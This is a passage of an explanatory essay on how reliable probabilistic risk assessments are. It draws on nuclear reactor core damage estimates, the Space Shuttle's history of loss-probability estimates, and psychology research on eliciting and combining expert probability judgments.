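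The reply is right that a world average is a poor estimate for any particular plant. It is less convincing as a defence of the models, because much of the evidence for how greatly plants differ in risk comes from the models themselves. The same argument could also be used to explain away each accident in turn. Leaving Chernobyl out of the count but keeping the same reactor-years raises the chance of the observed record from 4% to 18%. Leaving out Fukushima as well, because few plants face such large tsunamis, would make the models look very accurate. Siu and colleagues do accept that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt analysts to re-examine their usual practices.

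Critics also complained that the models had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues reply that a risk assessment does not predict the next accident, just as knowing the odds for two dice does not tell a gambler what the next throw will be. That is a fair defense for a single accident, but if accidents kept happening that the models rated as unlikely, there would be reason to re-examine the models.

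A model's individual estimates are easier to test than its total, because pumps and valves are roughly alike from plant to plant. The NRC compared failure rates in operating records with those in earlier risk assessments and found them generally consistent. For whole safety systems, the two sets of estimates agreed reasonably well for four of the five types tested, and the fifth had too little data to judge. Some early expert estimates of how often accidents would start were too high.

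Near misses are much more common than meltdowns, so they provide another test, with less reassuring results. Wheatley and colleagues report that plants' own risk models left out 30% of the significant near misses in the US between 2000 and 2010. This suggests that analysts are better at estimating how often a known part fails than at listing everything that can go wrong. The share of risk left out could be higher or lower than 30%, because the unmodelled events may have been more or less dangerous than the rest.

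### How much the answer depends on the analysts

Similar plants can get different core damage frequencies depending on who does the analysis. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, compared 11 Japanese pressurised-water reactors with 26 US reactors of the same generation. They included only accidents that begin inside the plant during normal operation, so that Japan's earthquakes and tsunamis would not affect the comparison, and they excluded internal flooding where they could.

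The Japanese figures were about ten times lower on average, although the individual figures listed suggest a factor closer to seven. Some of these older Japanese plants apparently had lower risk than new US designs. Older US assessments do not fully explain the gap, because there was no clear trend with the date of the report.

Narukawa and colleagues then looked for physical explanations. An earlier assessment found that the extra emergency facilities Japan required after Fukushima roughly halved core damage frequency at one plant. Some Japanese plants also switch automatically to a second source of cooling water, which removes a chance for operator error, but several US plants do this too. None of these differences could explain the whole gap. Japanese analysts also used lower failure rates for several important kinds of equipment, in some cases by a factor of about ten.

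The study couldn't measure how much each factor contributed, because nobody reran the Japanese models with US data. Better maintenance might also make Japanese equipment more reliable. Still, Narukawa and colleagues conclude that the low figures reflect the data and assumptions in the models and shouldn't be read as direct measures of safety. Many Japanese figures are now higher than they were in 2004, despite the equipment added since Fukushima, which suggests that the earlier models were too optimistic.

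This is weaker evidence than an experiment in which several teams independently model the same plant, because the two countries' reactors are not identical. But other comparisons also suggest that the choice of analysts matters. When Siu and colleagues compared studies from the 1980s, NRC-sponsored and industry-sponsored studies appeared to differ systematically. One major NRC study had to report separate earthquake results for two sets of expert estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur. Wheatley and colleagues note that results for different plants can vary by a factor of 100, partly because the plants differ in equipment and location and partly because the studies differ in method, quality and scope.

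The error ranges that analysts publish don't usually cover all this. In the older studies that reported a range, the upper end was typically at least about ten times the lower end. Siu and colleagues explain that such ranges reflect uncertainty about the numbers in the model, such as failure rates, but usually not about whether the model's structure is right. The ranges also exclude accidents outside the model's scope, such as sabotage. Most of the recent US estimates had no numerical range.

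### Comparing two versions of the same plant

A model can be useful for choosing between designs even when its total is badly wrong. Suppose the plant in the earlier example has a total core damage frequency of 50 per million reactor-years, of which the blackout sequence contributes 10. The owner is considering adding a third generator, in a separate building, that would work in nine out of ten blackouts. It would prevent 9 of those 10 accidents and reduce the total to 41.

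Now suppose the analysts have overlooked floods that would damage the core 50 times per million reactor-years, with or without the new generator. The true totals are 100 before the change and 91 after it. Both of the model's totals are too low by a factor of about two, but the difference between them is still 9, because the omitted floods add the same amount to each.

Errors do not cancel if they affect the part of the model that changes. If the plant loses outside power twice as often as the analysts think, the generator prevents 18 accidents per million reactor-years, not 9. If a fuel problem could disable all three generators, the generator prevents fewer accidents. Few errors cancel when two teams have modelled two different plants, as in the Japanese and US comparison, because each team makes its own errors. A comparison over time can also mix real improvement with changes in modelling.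 Estimates from the mid-1990s implied about a 1% chance of core damage somewhere in the US each year, compared with about 0.5% in the newer ones. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall to both changes at the plants and better models, but do not say how much each contributed.

The NRC's rules make use of the fact that risk models estimate changes in risk more reliably than total risk. When an owner asks to modify a plant, the NRC looks at the change in core damage frequency as well as the total, and treats an increase of less than one per million reactor-years as small. It calls this approach "risk-informed" because the calculation is only one part of the decision.

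Risk assessments have led to tighter requirements in some areas and looser ones in others. They led to the 1988 station blackout rule, which covers complete loss of alternating current, and helped owners identify changes that would reduce the danger from fires, earthquakes and floods at particular plants. But the NRC dropped or relaxed some requirements for controlling explosive gas after an accident, because models showed that the equipment would not help in the accidents that mattered most. It later allowed a less strict limit on the ageing of reactor vessels after new calculations put the risk of cracking much lower than before. Omitting an accident from an assessment is a bigger problem when the regulator loosens requirements, because the protection it removes might have helped against that accident.

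Regulators elsewhere differ in how much weight they give the numbers. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than 20 national organisations. A core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 is a common benchmark, but several countries accept 1 in 10,000 for existing plants, and the Netherlands sets a limit of 1 in a million. Swiss law contains a numerical limit, while the UK's regulator uses its targets to help with decisions. The regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria, although Swedish plant owners must choose and justify their own.

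The rules for changes to a plant also vary by country. South Korea rejects any change that would add more than 10 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, the Czech Republic allows increases of less than 5 if the total stays low enough, and Hungary allows no increase at all. These limits on changes are easier to defend than a limit on the total. The world's operating record is far too short to check whether a plant meets the Dutch limit of 1 in a million, and judging by the Japanese comparison, the choice of data and assumptions could decide whether the plant passes.

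## Allowing for what the model leaves out: the Space Shuttle

Reactor accidents are too rare to show how much risk a model leaves out. The Space Shuttle, a reusable US spacecraft, is a better test because managers, engineers and risk modellers all estimated the chance of losing one, and NASA flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Two shuttles were lost with their crews. In January 1986, on the 25th flight, hot gas escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the two solid-fuel boosters, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch. In 2003, foam insulation from the external fuel tank knocked a hole in the front edge of Columbia's wing, and hot gas got in through it as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere.

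### From probabilities to a list of critical parts

Early in the Apollo moon programme, NASA calculated the probability of success. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one analysis put it below 5%. NASA's head felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and lost nobody in space, which seemed to show that the calculations were worthless.

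The trouble was mainly in the inputs. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that the analysts allowed for uncertainty by entering deliberately pessimistic failure rates. The effect of this pessimism compounds across systems. If a mission needs 50 independent systems to work and each fails 1% of the time, it succeeds 61% of the time. If a cautious analyst enters 5% for each system instead, the estimated chance of success falls to 8%.

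For the Shuttle, NASA relied on engineering judgment and failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers asked how each part of the hardware could fail and wrote down the worst result. Any part whose failure could destroy the vehicle went on the Critical Items List. NASA's policy was not to fly with such parts, so each one needed a waiver with written reasons for keeping it. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that these reasons mostly justified the existing design, and that engineers put little effort into removing the danger.

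NASA was systematic about what could go wrong, but described how likely it was only in words. After Challenger, a review increased the list from 2,369 items to 4,686. NASA could not fix them all at once, and the list was a poor guide to which to fix first. As Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out, a single vital part that almost never fails can be less dangerous than several backups that often fail together. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, also note that verbal ratings made it impossible to add the risks up.

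### What people thought the risk was

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on Challenger, found that managers' and working engineers' estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle differed by a factor of about 1,000. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects the results of several models, including two early ones by the analysts Wiggins and Weatherwax. The last column of the table shows how many losses each estimate implies over 135 flights.

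| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses implied |
|---|---|---|
| **Before Challenger** | | |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Wiggins's model | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Weatherwax's model | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| **Between the accidents** | | |
| Study for the Galileo launch (ascent only) | 1 in 78 | 1.7 |
| 1995 model | 1 in 131 | 1.0 |
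| 1998 model | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| **After Columbia** | | |
| 2006 model | 1 in 67 | 2.0 |
| 2009 model | 1 in 85 | 1.6 |
| **Actual record** | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 | 2 |
| **Hamlin's 2011 reconstruction** | 1 in 12 or 1 in 9 at first, 1 in 90 near the end | 6 to 7 |

The managers' figure was badly wrong, but Wiggins's model also did poorly. If the risk of loss were 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be under 1%. Both early models were structured, so structure can't explain why one did so much better. The difference seems to have come from the failure estimate each used for the boosters.

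A NASA safety officer found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, or 1 in 25 for a Shuttle, which has two boosters. Jones describes an early study, apparently Wiggins's, that found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA then "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. A later Air Force study criticised the analysts for disregarding the data, apparently on the sponsor's instructions. Paté-Cornell and Dillon likewise report that NASA made early modellers use its experts' opinions as data, including a booster failure rate of 1 in 100,000 that was not based on any formal analysis.

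Outsiders objected before the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, a federal panel that reviewed launches carrying radioactive material put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, and its chairmen told NASA that their analysis could not support a figure as low as 1 in 100,000. Even the panel's figure now looks optimistic.

The engineers' "about 1 in 100" was far better than the managers' figure, but the engineers did not all agree on it. When Feynman asked about the Shuttle's main engines, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer said 1 or 2 in 100. Someone who decided to trust the engineers would still have had to choose between estimates that differed by a factor of 100 or more.

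Hamlin, Canga and colleagues say their 2009 result "highly agrees" with the flight record. It does, but this is weak evidence for the model because its builders knew about both accidents. The 1998 model is a fairer test because it came after Challenger and before Columbia. Its estimate of 1 in 234 was only about a third of the final loss rate, but one further accident is too little evidence to reject the model.

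### Rerunning the model for earlier flights

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, changed NASA's latest model to match the hardware and procedures of earlier flights and recalculated the risk at each stage. The risk for the early flights came out at around 1 in 10, far higher than almost anyone had said at the time.

Accounts differ on the risk of the first flight. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a newspaper report that gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, quotes 1 in 12 for the first flight from Hamlin's paper. The difference is most likely due to ejection seats, which were in use only on the first four flights. Orr's quotations from the paper describe accidents in which the "ejection seats fail to save the crew", so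 the 1 in 12 figure leaves out accidents the crew would have survived by ejecting, while the 1 in 9 figure probably includes them. A follow-up article, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), also lists disabling the seats among the changes that increased the calculated risk. If this explanation is right, the seats would have saved the crew in about a quarter of accidents.

The Shuttle's risk fell unevenly as NASA gained experience. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%. Benjamin and colleagues report that it later rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began to hit the spacecraft. Changes after Columbia then cut it by about 35%. By the end of the program, the calculated risk was 1 in 90.

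The first 25 flights hardly help in judging how far to believe the 1 in 10, because their one accident is compatible with both the newspaper's figures and the engineers' 1 in 100. If the newspaper's figures were right, the chance of one loss or none in those flights was about 25%. If the engineers' figure was right, the chance of at least one loss was 22%.

The record of the whole programme is a harder test of the reconstructed risks. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve to them, and adding up its values over the 135 flights gives six or seven expected losses. NASA lost two Shuttles. If the curve were right, the chance of losing two or fewer would have been about 4%. NASA may have been lucky, but the reconstruction may also be too pessimistic, because analysts who have seen foam destroy a wing could easily overrate the chance of this happening on any given earlier flight.

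### Multiplying by a factor

Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know how much to add to a model's result before accidents happen, so they first estimated how much a good model would have missed in the past. For the Shuttle, they took Hamlin's reconstruction and replaced its values for booster failure and debris strikes with the much lower ones from the final years. This was meant to show what a detailed assessment would have found before anyone had learned from Challenger and Columbia. For the first flight, the change lowered the total risk from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, so the full risk was 3.5 times the "known" risk. The ratio was about 5 before the 25th flight and about 3 before the 87th.

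They looked for similar ratios in other technologies:

| System | Early total risk divided by known risk | Where the "known" risk came from |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, before flight 25 | about 5 | The reconstruction, with two entries changed |
| Molniya/Soyuz rockets | about 10 | Failure rates in later launches |
| Atlas rockets | about 3 | Failure rates in later launches |
| Delta rockets | about 1 | Failure rates in later launches |
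| Early nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* |

For a new system, they recommend choosing a factor according to how people are building it. They recommend doubling the modelled risk for a cautious project that uses familiar technology under little time pressure. For a project with new technology, tight deadlines, a rigid hierarchy and at least as much concern for cost or schedule as for safety, they recommend multiplying it by about five, and in an extreme case by up to ten. If a model of a new spacecraft gives a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the factor is five, the owner should plan for 1 in 200. An agency that will accept a risk of 1 in 200 should therefore insist on a modelled risk of no more than 1 in 1,000.

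They use a multiplier because fixing a known danger often reduces unknown ones too. After Columbia, for example, NASA began to inspect the Shuttle's surface in orbit for foam damage, which could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. A repair to a single part would not reduce unknown dangers in this way.

This is a sensible correction, but the factors measure different things. Only the reactor figure compares a real prediction with what happened afterwards, and the 10 comes from stopping the count soon after Chernobyl. The rockets had no risk model to test. Benjamin and colleagues treated the slow improvement in later launches as the trend in known risk, extended it back to the first launch, and attributed the remaining early failures to omitted risk. Some of those failures may have come from faults that engineers knew about and hadn't had time to fix.

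The Shuttle ratio has a different weakness, which is that both of its numbers come from the same model. If the model overrates early debris strikes, it overrates the omitted risk too. The ratio also rests on a hypothetical assessment. The real assessments made before Challenger put the risk anywhere from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. The true risk was 1 in 10, so they were too low by factors of 3.5 to 1,000. The modellers all knew that boosters can explode. A factor of five might make up for risks that modellers don't know about, but it can't correct a model whose sponsor has replaced the failure data.

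Benjamin and colleagues would drop the correction after 125 flights if the risk has clearly levelled off. The Freon episode is a reason for some caution, because a small process change made a well-tested vehicle much more dangerous. AI developers work with new technology under severe time pressure, but nobody has the accident record needed to calculate a correction factor for what AI risk models leave out.

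Williams, Ross and Nieberding argue in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that most models leave out the human causes of failure. They reviewed more than 50 failures and serious incidents in spaceflight and related engineering, and traced most of them to human causes such as poor testing, not to unreliable parts. They propose that experts score a project on a dozen such causes. For one version of the Titan IV rocket, their method gave a 4.5% chance of failure, compared with an actual rate of 6.7%. That is reasonably close, but it is only one rocket, and many of the individual scores behind the estimate were wrong.

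### Adding the chance that the analysis is wrong

A multiplier does little to correct a very small estimate. Multiplying the managers' 1 in 100,000 by five gives 1 in 20,000, which is still absurdly low. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg suggested another approach in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about risks with tiny probabilities and enormous consequences, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. An assessment that puts such a risk at one in a billion is only as reliable as the argument behind it, and arguments contain mistakes far more often than once in a billion.

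If A means that the argument is sound and X is the accident, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first part is the modelled risk, weighted by the chance that the analysis is right. The second part is the risk if the analysis is wrong, weighted by the chance that it is wrong. Take a modelled risk of 10⁻⁶, a 1% chance of a flawed argument and a risk of 10⁻³ if it is flawed:

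(10⁻⁶ × 0.99) + (10⁻³ × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The total is 11 times the modelled risk, and about 90% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. More work on the model's inputs would barely change the total. Having somebody else check the argument would help more, since cutting the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The formula would have been useful for the Shuttle in 1985. Suppose an official was 90% sure that the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right. If it was wrong, the history of earlier rockets suggested a risk of about 1 in 25 from the boosters alone. Even though the official mostly believed the managers, he or she should have put the risk at (0.00001 × 0.9) + (0.04 × 0.1), or about 1 in 250, which is about 400 times their estimate.

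The formula's weakness is that both new inputs are usually guesses. In the first example, if the risk given a flaw were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³, the total would be hardly more than the original 10⁻⁶. The Shuttle official could draw on 2,900 rocket flights, but for a technology with no similar predecessors, the answer depends almost entirely on how dangerous the assessor thought it was before reading the analysis.

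Feynman used test records to allow for surprises in a more practical way. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. Engineers had probably fixed many of the causes, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so that meant one new kind of failure per 500 engine flights. He concluded that the chance of an engine failure ruining a mission was at least 1 in 500, before counting the problems that engineers already knew about. His estimate took some judgment, but he could make it without hindsight or a list of possible surprises.

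### Would a narrative have caught it?

The engineers' warnings about Challenger are the best argument for expert narrative in the Shuttle's history. According to NASA (2021), the agency had serious concerns about the booster joint as early as October 1977 and recommended a redesign. A review accepted a modified joint in 1980, and hot gas eroded an O-ring on the second flight. Just before Challenger's launch, engineers warned that nobody had launched in such cold weather. They had identified the part that would fail and the conditions in which it would fail, which no overall probability could have done.

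But other people at NASA also reasoned from expertise and reached the opposite conclusion. Officials noted that the cut that made a ring fail in a test was three times as deep as the earlier erosion, and they called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman pointed out that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. A new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam does not have a safety factor of three.

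Officials also had a formula that predicted how much rubber would burn away. It was fitted to data on a similar material and had erosion rising as the 0.58 power of the heat. Some of the measurements were twice the fitted value and others were half of it, so the data did not justify giving the exponent to two decimal places. The officials' narrative and the calculation supported each other, but both were wrong.

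The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the wider pattern the "normalization of deviance". As Jones recounts, she found that managers had mostly followed the rules. Each time an O-ring eroded and the Shuttle came home, the damage seemed more normal and the next waiver was easier to write. The formal launch process also required quantitative data to stop a flight, even though NASA had accepted judgment as grounds for believing the Shuttle safe. This put engineers who were worried but had no figures at a disadvantage.

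Better estimates of the risk were available. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite work by Kaplan showing that an analysis of the Shuttle's near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher risk. According to Pearlman, the Shuttle programme's manager said in 2011 of the early danger that "there was no way to know at the time". Nobody could have known that the risk was 1 in 10, but the safety officer's rocket count and Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35 were enough to show that the official figure was badly wrong.

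Columbia is harder to use as evidence for either method. In the early 1990s, a probabilistic study of the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles estimated that they accounted for about 10% of the total risk, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that. It also identified foam from the external tank as a source of damage. About a decade later, foam from the tank destroyed Columbia, although it hit the edge of the wing and not the tiles the study covered. An engineer inspecting tiles might not have connected damage to the foam, because one NASA centre managed the tank and another managed the tiles. Paté-Cornell and Dillon still cited this as an example of poor communication in 2001, two years before the accident.

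## Asking experts for probabilities, whole or in parts

An assessor without failure records has to ask experts for estimates, which may differ as much as the engineers' estimates for the Shuttle's main engines. The assessor can ask for the probability of an accident directly, or ask for the probabilities of its parts and calculate the accident's probability from them. Either way, someone has to combine the experts' answers. Psychologists have tested ways of asking for estimates and combining them, mostly with questions whose correct answers they could look up.

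### When splitting a question helps

People are bad at judging very large and very small quantities directly. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which students and members of a US civic group estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They typically estimated 183 deaths from botulism (the true figure was 2) and about 7,100 from strokes (the true figure was 209,100).

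Breaking a quantity into familiar parts might avoid the problem. Hardly anyone could directly estimate how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970, but most people could guess the number of households, the share with a Polaroid camera and the number of packs each of those households used. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested questions of this kind and concluded that splitting them usually improves accuracy and rarely reduces it.

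Armstrong later became more cautious. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people about ten quantities. Some estimated each quantity whole, while others estimated parts that the researchers then multiplied. The table gives the average error for five of the quantities as a ratio, so 2 means the estimate was double or half the right answer.

| Quantity | Right answer | Error when estimated whole | Error when estimated in parts |
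|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, and worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong put the typical gain for the large quantities at about 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a gain of about four-fold, which is still substantial.

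They concluded that splitting a question helps when the whole is hard to judge, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't tend to go in the same direction. The parts of the question about Argentine immigrants were as hard to judge as the whole. One part was the US population, which participants typically got wrong by a factor of two.

An accident probability of one in a million is also an extreme quantity that people find hard to judge, so the experiment offers some support for splitting it into parts. But the extreme quantities that MacGregor and Armstrong tested were all large numbers from almanacs. They included no small probabilities and nothing about events that had never happened.

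Experts can also split a probability into parts that are averaged rather than multiplied. Suppose an expert has to estimate the chance that the hospital's basement will flood next year. She puts the chance of a very wet winter at 30%, and thinks the basement would flood in 10% of very wet winters and 2% of others. Her answer is (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.7 × 0.02), or 4.4%. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, compared this method with direct estimates in two experiments, in which business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. The split estimates were more accurate, and more consistent when the students answered the same questions again. Averaging seems to have cancelled some of the random error and moderated answers that were too close to 0 or 100%. This is a good reason to ask experts about the conditions an event depends on,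 but only weak support for splitting up long accident sequences, where the parts are multiplied.

### How errors build up in a long chain

Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of 3. If all ten errors are in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If the errors are independent, some of the high estimates cancel some of the low ones. Multiplying the factors adds the logarithms of their errors, and the typical size of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so the result is typically wrong by a factor of 3^√10, or about 32.

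Real errors are likely to fall somewhere between these cases:

| How the ten errors are related | Typical error in the result |
|---|---|
| Independent | a factor of 32 |
| Correlation of 0.2 between every pair | a factor of 330 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | a factor of 3,500 |
| All in the same direction | a factor of 59,000 |

Even a weak tendency for the estimates to err in the same direction makes the combined estimate much less accurate, and that tendency can easily arise. One cautious expert may supply all ten estimates, or ten experts may have read the same optimistic test report. The Apollo analysts introduced such a bias on purpose when they entered pessimistic failure rates.

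Splitting a probability into parts is worthwhile only if the calculated result is closer to the truth than a direct guess. If an expert's direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10, multiplying ten independent parts will do better only if each part is typically wrong by less than a factor of about 2. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a general formula for the random error in a split estimate, based on the errors in its parts. Builders and critics of models of AI-assisted cyber attacks disagree about whether splitting makes the estimates more accurate.

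Multiplying experts' best guesses can also make a model understate the average loss. Suppose each true factor is equally likely to be three times the expert's best guess or a third of it. Its average is then (3 + 1/3) / 2 = 1.67 times the guess, so the product of ten such factors averages 1.67¹⁰, or about 165 times the product of the guesses. The product of the guesses is still the middle of the range of possible results, but an insurer who used it as the expected loss would charge far too little. Careful modellers therefore ask for a range for each factor, draw random values from all the ranges thousands of times, and look at how the results spread out.

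### Missing branches and inflated ones

The way an assessor divides up a problem also changes the numbers that experts give. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how many failures in every 100 each branch would cause. The full tree had six named branches, such as battery and ignition problems, and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a version with three of the named branches missing. They should have moved the missing failures into "other", but mostly they did not. A group of car mechanics did better. The results are in Slovic and colleagues' paper:

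| Who saw the shortened tree | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (no starter, ignition or vandalism branches) | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students (no battery, fuel or engine branches) | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics (no starter, ignition or vandalism branches) | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only about a sixth of the missing failures to the catch-all branch in one version and just over a quarter in the other. They blamed most of the rest on the branches they could see. Without the starter, ignition and vandalism branches, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower chance that a car would fail to start.

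The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, moved about 40% of the missing failures. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as ordinary people, which seems harsh, although only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about a subject corrected better, but not fully, for missing branches.

Expert reviewers may not spot what a model leaves out. The mechanics missed much of what had been omitted, even though the causes of a car not starting are familiar. The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) argues that gaps are probably harder to notice in intelligence work, and advises analysts to write down what information is missing, consider what it might show and adjust their confidence to match. Reviewers of a risk model could similarly list the causes themselves before they look at the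 model's list.

An assessor who asks about each branch separately may get the opposite error. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people judge the same event to be more likely when its description spells out the ways it could happen. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested this on 52 physicians in Tel Aviv, who read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician judged the chance of one of four outcomes. On average, they gave 14% to dying in hospital, 26% to leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% to living for one to ten years, and 69% to living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, but the four averages add up to 164%.

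The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students in Toronto gave a man an average 78% chance of surviving his stay in hospital, and another group gave the same man a 21% chance of dying there. In another experiment, the way a case was described changed what students recommended for a woman with a fever and headache. When the description named five possible diagnoses, 32% recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% when it named only sinusitis.

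If the outcomes must add up to 100%, an assessor can notice when the estimates exceed that and scale them down. The yearly frequency of battery fires has no fixed total, so nobody would notice if separate estimates for eight causes added up to far too much. Two teams could get different totals from the same experts just because one divided the causes more finely. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail and spelling out the alternatives to whichever one the doctor has in mind. But the error can go either way. Wisniewski and co-authors found that naming atypical examples of an event made it seem less likely, so assessors can't shrink every total by a standard amount.

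### Why a detailed story seems likely

Expert narratives have a related weakness, because extra detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

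The invasion and the suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people were influenced by how likely the suspension would be if the invasion happened. Students made the same mistake about natural disasters. They gave a probability of 3.1% to an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people, but only 2.2% to a flood anywhere in North America that would drown as many.

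An event tree prevents this error because each further step multiplies the frequency by a number no greater than one. It also helps when a long plan can look safer than it is, because it combines the small chances of failure at each step.

Tversky and Kahneman still thought that scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but they objected to using them as the main way to judge probability. Comparing alternatives side by side may also help. In a problem about rolls of a die, most people bet on the less likely of two sequences, but 76% of another group recognised the correct argument when they saw it next to the tempting one. A reader of a narrative can make a similar comparison by deleting a detail and asking whether the shorter story is at least as likely.

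### Weighting experts by how well they do

Experts also tend to be too sure of their answers. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none contained it. In other experiments, ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20–50% of the time.

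Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method in the 1980s that uses such tests to decide how much weight to give each expert. The experts answer the questions the assessor cares about, along with calibration questions from the same field whose answers the assessor knows or will soon find out. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time and above the high value 5% of the time.

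Cooke's method gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, do at least as badly on the calibration questions. Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a broad background range. The assessor multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and can drop anyone whose accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. In this invented example, two experts answer 20 calibration questions:

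| Where the true answers fell | Ideal | Ahmed | Birgit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between the low and middle values | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between the middle and high values | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Above the high value | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Statistical accuracy** | 1 | 0.97 | 0.00014 |
| **Information (assumed)** | – | 1 | 2 |
| **Weight before rescaling** | – | 0.97 | 0.00028 |

Birgit's ranges were narrower, but half of them missed the true value. Ahmed gets more than 99.9% of the weight, because Birgit's misses lower her statistical accuracy score too much for narrow ranges to make up for it. An ordinary average would have given them equal weight.

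A fair test of the method has to use different questions from the ones that set the weights. In 2008, Robert Clemen ran such a test on 14 studies and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 later studies. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies. The combined estimates were much more precise but somewhat less well calibrated. This is encouraging, although Cooke was testing his own method.

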